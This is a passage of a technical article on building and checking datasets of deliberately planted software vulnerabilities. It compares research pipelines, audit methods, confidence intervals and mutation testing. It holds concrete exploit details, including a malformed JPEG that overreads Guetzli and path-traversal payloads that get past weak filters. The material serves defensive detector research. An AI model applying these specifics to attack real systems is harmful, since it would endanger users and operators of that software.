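Accept if 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 hold for one version of the code
and one PoV.
```

The last line is needed because passing check 5 with one input and check 6 with another doesn't show that the planted filter flaw causes the leak. Likewise, if the code changes partway through the checks, a result for the old version may not hold for the new one.

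### Requiring a working exploit

CyberForge, by Lbath and colleagues, uses an acceptance rule of this kind for C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A project qualifies only if its own tests all pass, with identical results in five runs, because an unreliable test could cause a good sample to be rejected. The researchers found 100 such projects.

They plant flaws by two routes. In the first, an agent weakens one safety check in a function that an existing fuzzing program reaches. The altered project must still build and pass its unit tests. The agent then writes a PoV, and a fuzzer also runs for up to 90 seconds to find one. A PoV from either source is accepted if it passes the differential check. A failed candidate is retried once.

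One accepted flaw is in Guetzli, Google's JPEG compressor. Each segment of a JPEG file includes its own length, and Guetzli checks both that this length is legal and that the file contains that many bytes. The agent removed the second check. The PoV is a 504-byte file with a segment whose stated length is 65,535 bytes, so the altered program reads far past the end of its input. Normal images still work, so the unit tests passed.

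The second route plants a flaw in a place that resembles past vulnerabilities, or in a suitable place that agents find by exploring the project. If the build or the tests fail, the sample returns to the agent that planted the flaw. If they pass, another agent traces the data flow backwards from the flaw. The sample also goes back if no outside input can reach the flaw. Otherwise, a third agent uses the path to construct a PoV. The final step runs the differential check and compares the sanitizer's error type and location with the intended ones. After a fixed number of failed PoVs, the process starts over with a new flaw.

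The two routes made 16,172 attempts and produced 1,034 accepted flaws, or 6.4%. The first route supplied 643 and the second 391. For the second route, Lbath and colleagues also measured what each part of the process contributes:

| Version of the process | Builds and passes unit tests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| With data-flow analysis | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With retries | 77.6% | 3.5% |
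| With both | 77.6% | 7.5% |

Two-thirds of the single-pass attempts built and passed the tests, but none yielded a confirmed flaw. A good sample must build and pass the tests, but doing so is almost no evidence that it contains the flaw.

The last two rows show the value of routing. Adding data-flow analysis more than doubled the share accepted, while the share that built stayed the same. The analysis used about 10% of the route's input tokens. It presumably helped most by showing the next agent how to reach the flaw.

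The 7.5% yield partly measures how good the pipeline is at finding PoVs. The most common cause of failure was a PoV that never triggered (44.6% for the first route and 33.1% for the second), and some of those samples may well contain their flaw. Replaying inputs from the fuzzer raised the first route's yield substantially without any change to how the agent planted flaws, so the earlier checks had missed flaws that were already there.

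(The breakdown by stage is harder to interpret. The second route reportedly lost 58.8% of its candidates at the injection stage, although 77.6% of attempts in the table built and passed the tests. The two figures probably come from different counts.)

The timings also show why a static filter would be a poor addition just before the final check. An attempt by the second route takes a median of 27 minutes. The replay and the differential check take about five seconds each in the first route, where the researchers timed them separately. Discarding a sample just before the final check would therefore save only about five seconds, after most of the time had already been spent. At the prices of hosted models, the whole corpus would have cost $433 to generate, or 42 cents per accepted flaw.

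### Leaving the last checks to a person

Migliaccio and colleagues had one person do most of the validation, so they had a stronger reason to put the cheap steps first. They worked with 14 contracts in Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, and 49 types of flaw. One model judged ten times whether each type could fit each contract, and pairs with a "yes" in more than half the runs went on to a second model, which planted the flaw. That model produced 997 outputs:

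| Step | Left | Lost | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 193 | 804 | outputs that differ only in whitespace |
| A: compile and run | 150 | 43 | contracts that don't compile, deploy or run |
| B: inspect the edit | 89 | 61 | edits that miss the intended flaw or break the rules for editing |
| C: compare behaviour | 44 | 45 | contracts in which something else changed too |
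| D: confirm the flaw | 32 | 12 | flaws of the wrong type, or with no feasible attack |

Comparing the outputs as text took the least compute of any step and removed by far the most outputs, because the model had ten attempts at each pair and mostly repeated the same edit. This comparison can still miss duplicates, since it counts two outputs as distinct if only their comments differ.

Old compilers caused much of the loss in step A. Of the 43 failures, 40 were in contracts written for early versions of Solidity, and in 26 cases the model had used features that the contract's compiler doesn't support. A builder could avoid many of these failures by telling the model which version to write for or by choosing newer contracts.

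Steps B to D required 283 manual inspections (150, 89 and 44, respectively). In step D, the evaluator simulated the sequence of transactions an attacker would use. Migliaccio and colleagues suggest automating step C by running the original and the altered contract on the same inputs and comparing the results. Once automated, step C should run before step B, so that the evaluator has fewer edits to read.

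Their yield is 16.6% of the distinct contracts but only 3.2% of the outputs. Neither figure is directly comparable with CyberForge's 6.4%, because one CyberForge attempt can include several retries. Readers can learn little from a yield unless the builder says what counts as an attempt.

The researchers also tried a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, on three of the contracts. The evaluator accepted 9 of its 25 candidates, and those 9 had the same kinds of flaw that the small model had managed to produce. Migliaccio and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is intrinsic to the task and doesn't depend on the model's size, but 25 candidates in three simple contracts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

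### Requiring two tools to agree

*VulnScout-C* checks the C programs in its training set, VulnScout, with both the model checker ESBMC and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. A generator receives a CWE and an instruction to write either a vulnerable program or a safe one. The pipeline keeps a vulnerable program only if ESBMC finds a violation and the language model confirms the flaw. It keeps a safe program only if ESBMC finishes without finding a violation and the language model finds no problem.

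Of 52,714 generated programs, the pipeline kept 33,565 (63.7%), labelling 19,239 vulnerable and 14,326 safe. When the two tools disagree, as they did on about 18.4% of the candidates, the pipeline discards the program and requests a new one. Programs that don't compile, or on which ESBMC exceeds its 30-second limit, go to a repair agent for up to five rounds. A verifier should, as this pipeline does, treat disagreement between checks differently from a check that didn't finish.

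The rule's weak point is that it requires ESBMC to find a violation, but not one that matches the intended CWE. VulnScout contains 759 programs labelled with SQL injection, 1,092 with path traversal, 758 with command injection, 844 with hard-coded credentials, 774 with poorly protected credentials and 656 with broken cryptography. Together they make up a quarter of the vulnerable programs. None of these flaws violates the properties that ESBMC normally checks, such as memory safety. Unless the programs contain assertions written to detect these flaws, ESBMC must have found a different violation, and only the language model's verdict supports the label.

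This could even bias the filter toward worse samples. If a program has an SQL injection but no memory errors, ESBMC finds no violation, the language model reports the injection, and the pipeline discards the program because the two disagree. If the same program also has a buffer overflow, the pipeline keeps it.

Another reason for doubt is that ESBMC found 53 of the 150 flaws in CASTLE, a benchmark of small hand-written C programs that covers the same 25 CWEs. The generated programs may have passed so often because their flaws were easier to find, but violations unrelated to their labels would also explain it. A builder can avoid passing programs on unrelated violations by accepting only those that match the record, and by using a different check for flaw types that ESBMC doesn't cover.

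Adding VulnScout to three other training datasets raised a small detector's F1 score on CASTLE from 0.33 to 0.82. The researchers take this as a sign that data on which two verifiers agree makes a better training signal. But they didn't test an unfiltered version of VulnScout, so the gain could come from the filter or from thousands of extra programs covering exactly the CWEs in the test.

### Checking without running the code

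*AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that plants flaws in single C and C++ functions and never runs the code. *CyberForge*, written by a team that includes everyone who built AVIATOR, classes the pipeline as statically validated.

AVIATOR first compares the altered function with the original. If only whitespace or comments have changed, a model has to plant the flaw again. A second model then checks the changes and corrects them if necessary, and a third reviews them. Cppcheck, a free scanner for C and C++, then scans the code, but its report alone can't cause a sample to be rejected. A fourth model uses the report, the changes and the CWE description to decide whether the flaw is present. If it decides the flaw is absent, another model tries once to fix the sample, and then the process restarts. The limit is ten attempts.

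This arrangement suits a scanner that misses many flaws. On CASTLE, Cppcheck found only 19 of the 150 flaws, so a pipeline that kept only the samples Cppcheck flagged would discard most of the good ones.

The reported success rates are 95% on a set of small test programs, 91% on programs from FormAI, and 93% on functions from real projects. A single model working alone reached 31% on FormAI. ESBMC checked the first two sets after the pipeline had finished, and three of the researchers checked the third by hand. ESBMC had no part in accepting the samples, so its verdicts are an independent test of the pipeline. However, they only cover flaws that ESBMC can find, since the researchers chose those test programs accordingly.

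AVIATOR's 93% is the share of finished samples that contain a weakness, whereas CyberForge's 7.5% is the share of attempts for which the pipeline also found a working PoV, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The standards also differ. Lbath and colleagues say that their hand assessment covers weaknesses, not confirmed vulnerabilities, which would require a demonstrated exploit. AVIATOR counts a missing length check as a success even if the caller has already checked the length. That standard may be good enough for training a detector that reads single functions, but not for training an agent.

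### Retries

Retries raise the yield, but they also give the verifier more chances to accept a sample that lacks the flaw. Suppose the builder asks for a path traversal flaw in a program that never opens a file. Every attempt will lack the flaw. If the verifier accepts 2% of clean samples, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. A request that the model can satisfy usually succeeds early, so late attempts come mostly from requests that are hard or impossible. The builder should limit the number of attempts, record which one was accepted, and look more closely at samples that needed many.

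Repeating only the check carries a different risk. If a language-model judge gives inconsistent answers on a sample and the pipeline reruns it until it returns a yes, the final verdict is very weak evidence that the flaw is present. The same applies to trying one proof of vulnerability (PoV) after another, unless each must pass the full acceptance rule.

A repaired sample should go back through every check that the repair could have affected. VulnScout repeats both of its checks after every repair. AVIATOR sends a repaired function back to Cppcheck and the final model, but not to the two models that examine the changes. A repair that adds the missing flaw but breaks something else therefore gets fewer checks than the original edit did.

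### Strict checks favour easy flaws

Even a pipeline with no false accepts can produce a misleading dataset. For example, half of the flaws in the 600 flawed samples above might be easy to check and half hard. If the filter passes all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and execution passes 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, the average pass rates are still 80% and 70%. If the errors are also independent within each group, the pipeline accepts 270 easy flaws and 90 hard ones, so the easy share rises from 50% to 75%.

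A detector that finds 90% of the easy flaws and 30% of the hard ones would have a recall of 60% on the original samples but 75% on the accepted ones, even though every label in the accepted set is correct.

The smart contracts show this happening. Survival was highest in short contracts with few branches and lowest in long ones with many. It was also higher for missing or weak checks, which the model can create with a small local edit, than for flaws in an algorithm or in how a contract sets up its data. Migliaccio and colleagues call this a "systematic bias" and warn against applying results from their dataset to other kinds of flaw. (They state that the 32 contracts cover 25 types, which is also the number that entered the planting step. They also say that coverage narrowed along the way, so the figure for the survivors may be too high.)

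In CyberForge, the method of finding PoVs affects which types of flaws are accepted. The fuzzer-guided route covers only 15 CWE types, and four of them, all common memory or boundary errors, make up 79% of its accepted flaws. The agents' route adds 48 types, but many have only one or two examples, and path traversal has four. A user who needs one of these types can't assume that a corpus with 63 types has enough examples of it.

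Lbath and colleagues also compared their edits with real security patches by measuring the largest gap between the two distributions, with the gap between two sets of real patches as a baseline. For the number of functions changed, the gap was 0.165, below the baseline of 0.190. It was above the baseline for the number of files (0.123 against 0.065) and the number of separate blocks of changes (0.243 against 0.205). The edits are roughly as local as real patches, but these measures don't cover whether the flaws are as hard to find as real ones.

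A builder can limit the bias by setting a target for each type and making more attempts at the types that fail most. Publishing how many samples of each type entered and left each step also lets users see what the checks removed.

### Testing a scanner on samples it selected

The bias is worst when a tool helps select the samples and is then evaluated on them. The static filter in the invented case finds 80% of the flaws, but it finds 100% on the finished dataset because every accepted sample is one it flagged. Likewise, ESBMC with the same settings would miss no flaws and raise no false alarms on VulnScout. Tools that work in a similar way would also benefit, though less. The researchers avoided this problem by testing their own detector on CASTLE.

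Using scanners to select contracts before planting flaws can bias a later evaluation in a scanner's favour. Migliaccio and colleagues started with 47,398 real contracts and kept the 2,862 on which none of nine scanners reported anything. They checked their final 14 contracts with three scanners, then later compared the same three on the finished dataset. Slither, one of the three, raised no false alarms there. This may be weak evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers had chosen contracts on which scanners tend to report nothing.

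The dataset gives a less biased measure of how often scanners miss flaws, because no scanner had to confirm the planted ones. Slither missed 8 of the 19 flaws it could have found. The other 13 contracts were too old for any of the three tools to analyse. Leaving them out introduces another selection effect, because the comparison then covers only contracts the tools can handle.

The simplest remedy is to use a scanner's result only to route samples or as part of the record, as in step 3 of the pipeline for `files.py`, and never to decide acceptance. If the builder can't run every sample, running a random selection of the scanner's rejects is enough. In the invented case, the filter rejects 420 samples. If the builder runs 100 of these and confirms 20 flaws, each confirmed flaw represents 4.2 rejected samples, so the rejects contain an estimated 84 flaws. Adding the 336 flaws accepted in the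 normal way gives an estimated total of 420 flaws, which puts the filter's estimated recall back at 336/420, or 80%.

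## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

The pass rates in the invented pipeline are exact only because they are made up. With a real verifier, the builder has to estimate them from both a reference set of samples whose correct verdict is known in advance and a hand audit of the verifier's verdicts on generated samples.

### A reference set with known answers

A reference set contains flawed samples, clean twins and near misses, which resemble the planted flaw but should fail the check. Ideally, its author is someone who didn't write the verifier's rules. A small set for the file-reading function could look like this:

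| Sample | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `files.py` with its Flask caller | accept | a faulty PoV or environment |
| the same, with the filter written as `re.sub` | accept | a static rule that is too narrow |
| `files_clean.py` | reject | a rule that doesn't recognise the path check |
| the looping filter, which absolute paths still get past | reject | no check that the flaw is in the right place |
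| `files.py` with a caller that always passes `"report.txt"` | reject | no check that an attacker can reach the flaw |
| the weak filter followed by the `commonpath` check | reject | a rule that looks only for the weak construct |
| `files.py` with a missing library | could not be tested | a crash counted as a result |

A verifier that delivers the PoV through `call.py` would wrongly accept the sample with the fixed file name, because `call.py` bypasses the caller.

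As with a model judge, file names, comments and sample order must not reveal to the verifier which samples contain the flaw. If someone changes a rule because of a mistake on the reference set, the next measurement needs new samples.

Precision on the reference set doesn't carry over to generated code, because it depends on the mix of samples the builder chose. Doubling the number of near misses would lower precision even if the verifier stayed the same. The verifier's acceptance rate for each kind of sample is more useful, but it covers only the variants that somebody thought of.

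### Auditing accepted and rejected samples

For the audit, the builder draws one random sample from the accepted items and another from the rejected ones. Two experts label each item independently. They get the written record of the flaw but not the verifier's verdict, and they discuss their disagreements afterwards.

Manual review is slow. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers reviewed 300 functions from existing datasets, which took more than 150 hours. At that pace, an audit of 200 samples would take about 100 hours. Each researcher had 15 minutes per function, and if neither could decide in that time, the function counted as "no decision". The two agreed on 82% of the functions before discussing them.

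Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 generated samples, and the experts audit 100 from each group:

| | Samples | Flawed, of 100 audited | Estimated flawed | Estimated clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 94 | 564 | 36 |
| Rejected | 400 | 25 | 100 | 300 |

Six of the 100 audited accepts are clean, so the false-accept share is 6%. The rejected group contains an estimated 100 flawed samples, so the verifier found 564 of 664, a recall of 85%.

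Auditing only the accepted samples would give the same 6% but would not measure recall, which would be 99% if 1 in 100 rejected samples contained the flaw and 64% if 80 in 100 did.

Nong and colleagues used the same arithmetic to audit the papers excluded from their literature search. A second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found 7 that belonged in the survey. The sample deliberately over-represented small categories, so they weighted each category by its size, which lowered the estimated share of wrong exclusions from 5.7% to 4.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. An earlier pass over all 808 exclusions had restored 217 papers, and 155 of those contained executable material such as exploits. Most of the screening errors therefore involved one type of paper, a pattern that an audit of the included papers could not have revealed.

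Experts need more than a failed attack to label a rejected sample as clean. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 5 try to trigger the flaw in every function that three C and C++ datasets label as vulnerable. The agent could overturn a label only if it met seven conditions. For example, the disputed line had to run, the oracle had to be able to detect the suspected flaw, and the agent had to list what it had tried. It also had to explain from the source code why the function wasn't at fault. If the agent couldn't trigger the flaw but didn't meet all these requirements, the function stayed undecided.

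The two researchers then reviewed 581 randomly chosen decisions without knowing the agent's verdicts. They agreed with the agent on 273 of the 300 labels it had confirmed (91%) and 272 of the 281 it had overturned (97%). They didn't sample the roughly 8,500 functions without a decision, so the review doesn't show how many of those are flawed.

### Intervals for small audits

If 94 of 100 audited accepts are right, the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If many builders ran such audits and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The Wilson interval works well for shares near 0% or 100%:

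(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²)]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of audited samples, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.94 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 87.5% to 97.2%. With the same share and 400 samples, it runs from 91.2% to 95.9%, so halving the width takes four times as many samples.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], fails when every audited sample is correct. For 20 correct samples out of 20, it gives a zero-width interval, from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

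Groups this small are common when the builder reports results by weakness type. For example, the 94 correct accepts might be 20 out of 20 for three types, 19 out of 20 for a fourth, and 15 out of 20 for SQL injection. The interval for SQL injection would then be 53% to 89%. That possible problem can't be seen in the overall figure, and 20 samples are too few to estimate its size.

Migliaccio and colleagues audited 108 of the 6,860 decisions in which a model judged whether a type of flaw could fit a smart contract. They found 3 false positives and 23 false negatives. They give an interval for accuracy, and the same formula gives intervals for precision and recall:

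| Measure | Correct | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 of 108 | 75.9% | 67% to 83% |
| Precision | 64 of 67 | 95.5% | 88% to 98% |
| Recall | 64 of 87 | 73.6% | 63% to 82% |

These figures describe judgements about whether a flaw could be injected, made before the model had planted anything. They don't show how often a finished contract contained its flaw. A single evaluator later judged whether each one did, so there is no measure of agreement between evaluators on that question.

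The intervals also account only for random sampling error. Migliaccio and colleagues balanced their sample between "yes" and "no" answers, although most pairs of contract and flaw received few or no "yes" answers. The balancing doesn't distort precision much, because precision depends only on the "yes" answers, but recall depends on both. Of the 41 "no" answers in the sample, 23 were wrong. If, hypothetically, a fifth of all 6,860 answers were "yes" and the error rates were the same throughout, recall would be about 30% instead of 73.6%, though the "no" answers outside the sample may be more accurate. A builder who audits equal numbers of accepts and rejects has to weight each group's results by its actual size, as in the table of 1,000 samples.

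### Audits of existing datasets

In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 functions labelled as vulnerable from each of four datasets. The table compares their results with those of Risse and colleagues, who checked 100 per dataset, and with the verdicts of Zhang and Chen's agent. The ranges are Wilson intervals.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct, Croft and colleagues | Correct, Risse and colleagues | Confirmed / overturned, Zhang and Chen |
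|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | flaws written from fixed patterns | 100% (95–100%) | | |
| Devign | security fixes, partly checked by hand | 80% (69–88%) | 47% (38–57%) | |
| Big-Vul | fixes linked to public vulnerability reports | 54% (43–65%) | 39% (30–49%) | 40% / 43% |
| DiverseVul | security fixes | | 65% (55–74%) | 56% / 11% |
| PrimeVul | security fixes, with stricter labelling | | | 92% / 1% |
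| D2A | scanner warnings that disappear after a fix | 29% (19–40%) | | |

Many of the wrong labels come from treating every function that a security fix changes as vulnerable. In one case from Zhang and Chen, a fix to the compression library zstd changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable, but only one was missing a check. The fix added only debugging messages to the other three.

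Chance can't explain the gap between 80% and 47% for Devign, because the intervals don't overlap. The two teams used different criteria. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the function was relevant to the reported vulnerability, and they counted ambiguous cases as correct. Risse and colleagues accepted it only if the function was the source of the vulnerability. Experts who audit a planted flaw can avoid this inconsistency if they have a record of the flaw's type, its location and what doesn't count as the flaw.

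Juliet is the only one of these datasets with planted flaws, and all 70 of its labels were correct. But its flaws follow fixed patterns, so the result doesn't apply to flaws planted by a language model. A quarter of Juliet's functions also have an identical copy with the opposite label, which an audit of the flawed half can't detect. These are often helper functions that do damage only when another function passes them certain values.

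### Labels that the code can't settle

An expert who sees only such a helper function can't label it correctly. Risse and colleagues found that for all 151 functions they judged to be actually vulnerable, the label depended on something outside the function, usually another function it called or the values its callers passed in.

Seeing more of the code often helps, but not always. In *Mono*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents search the whole project for context. They still estimate that for 16.7% of the vulnerabilities in the MegaVul dataset, nobody can determine what the patch fixes by reading the code. One example is a patch that removes a line giving service accounts a placeholder e-mail address. The line looks harmless and is a flaw only because of an unwritten rule that such accounts must not have one.

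A builder who plants flaws can supply the missing information, as the Flask caller does for `files.py`. If the dataset must contain only bare functions, the label can state the condition, for example "vulnerable if `name` comes from a user". *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) similarly attaches to each finding in a vulnerability report the context in which it holds.

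### What wrong labels do to scores

If 6% of the samples labelled as flawed are clean, a perfect detector flags only 94% of them and appears to miss 6% of the flaws, while a detector that flags everything appears to miss none. In general, if *e* is the share of these labels that are wrong, *r* the detector's true recall and *f* the share of clean code that it flags, its measured recall is (1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*.

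Wrong labels can cause detectors to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose detector A finds 90% of the flaws and flags 5% of clean code, while detector B finds 88% and flags 60%. If 6% of the samples labeled as flawed are actually clean, A's measured recall is 84.9% and B's is 86.3%. Testing both detectors on clean twins would reveal B's false alarms.

Wrong labels can raise the score of a detector trained on the same dataset, because the detector learns to repeat them. Zhang and Chen tested five trained detectors on Big-Vul before and after correcting its labels. Every detector's F1 score fell, by 0.04 to 0.27. LineVul's precision dropped from 0.91 to 0.47, while its recall hardly changed.

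Retraining on corrected labels raised the F1 score of four of the five models on the corrected test set. But when the researchers removed the relabelled functions from that test set, only one of the four still scored higher than its old version. The other three models' gains depended on the relabelled functions, so they don't show that the models got better at finding flaws. Each result also comes from a single training run.

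### Correcting a measured rate

In tests of code-writing models, the result is usually the share of insecure code, and a builder can correct it for the verifier's known errors. Let *r* be the verifier's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of clean samples that it accepts as flawed. If the true share of flawed code is *t*, the verifier will report *q* = *tr* + (1 − *t*)*f*. Solving for *t* gives

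*t* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the audit of 1,000 samples, the verifier flagged 84.9% of the samples that contained the flaw (*r* = 0.849) and 36 of the 336 that did not (*f* = 0.107). If the same verifier flags 30% of another model's code, the corrected estimate of the share containing the flaw is (0.30 − 0.107)/(0.849 − 0.107), or 26%.

The correction becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close together, because any error in *q* or *f* is divided by a small number. Firouzi and Ghafari's figures for Semgrep imply a recall of 0.54, a false-alarm rate of about 0.32 and a flagged share of about 40%. The formula then gives 39%, which is correct because the rates come from the same samples. A false-alarm rate three points higher would give 29%, and one three points lower would give 46%. Sampling error alone could shift the rate by three points, even with about 660 clean samples.

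If *r* equals *f*, the flags contain no information and no correction is possible. If *q* is smaller than *f*, the formula gives a negative share, which means that the verifier can't distinguish the true rate from zero or that its error rates have changed.

A verifier's error rates can change a lot from one kind of code to another. Yu and colleagues' static queries flagged about 52% of the model-written programs. Correcting that figure with the rates from the original projects (83% recall, 13% false alarms) gives 55% insecure, but the exploits imply about 75%. On the model-written code, the queries had lower recall and a false-alarm rate of about 27%. A builder should therefore measure both rates on the kind of code being tested, vary them and the observed share within their intervals, and report the resulting range of corrected shares.

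### Testing the security tests

The verifier's tests may also have gaps. Mutation testing looks for them by making small changes to a program and checking whether any test fails. For a security test, the change removes or weakens a protection in clean code. The ordinary tests run first on the changed program, as they do on any sample.

Here are three such changes to `files_clean.py`, each tested with four attacks. The test folder contains a link to the secret file, `link.txt`, and a neighbouring folder, `files_old`, holds another secret.

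| Change | `....//secret.txt` | `../secret.txt` | `../files_old/secret.txt` | `link.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove the check on lines 8 and 9 | not found | secret returned | secret returned | secret returned |
| replace the `commonpath` test with `path.startswith(base)` | not found | `ValueError` | secret returned | `ValueError` |
| use `abspath` instead of `realpath` on line 7 | not found | `ValueError` | `ValueError` | secret returned |

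The PoV for the planted flaw, `....//secret.txt`, detects none of the three changes, even though the first one removes the protection completely. It works only on code that strips `../`, which makes it a good test for the weak filter. In the minimal twin, changing `while` to `if` turns the looping filter back into the weak one, and the PoV then returns the secret. But its failure on `files_clean.py` is poor evidence that the file is secure, so the verifier needs the other three attacks as well.

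The method also works for missing checks. If deleting `check_owner(invoice_id)` doesn't make the invoice test fail, the two test accounts may both have administrator rights, or another part of the program may enforce the same rule.

When the tests miss a change, someone has to check whether it created a flaw. For example, replacing `realpath(BASE_DIR)` with `BASE_DIR` on line 6 has no effect if the path to the base directory contains no symbolic links, so no attack could detect the change in that environment. The builder should leave such changes out of the count and write a new attack for each other missed change.
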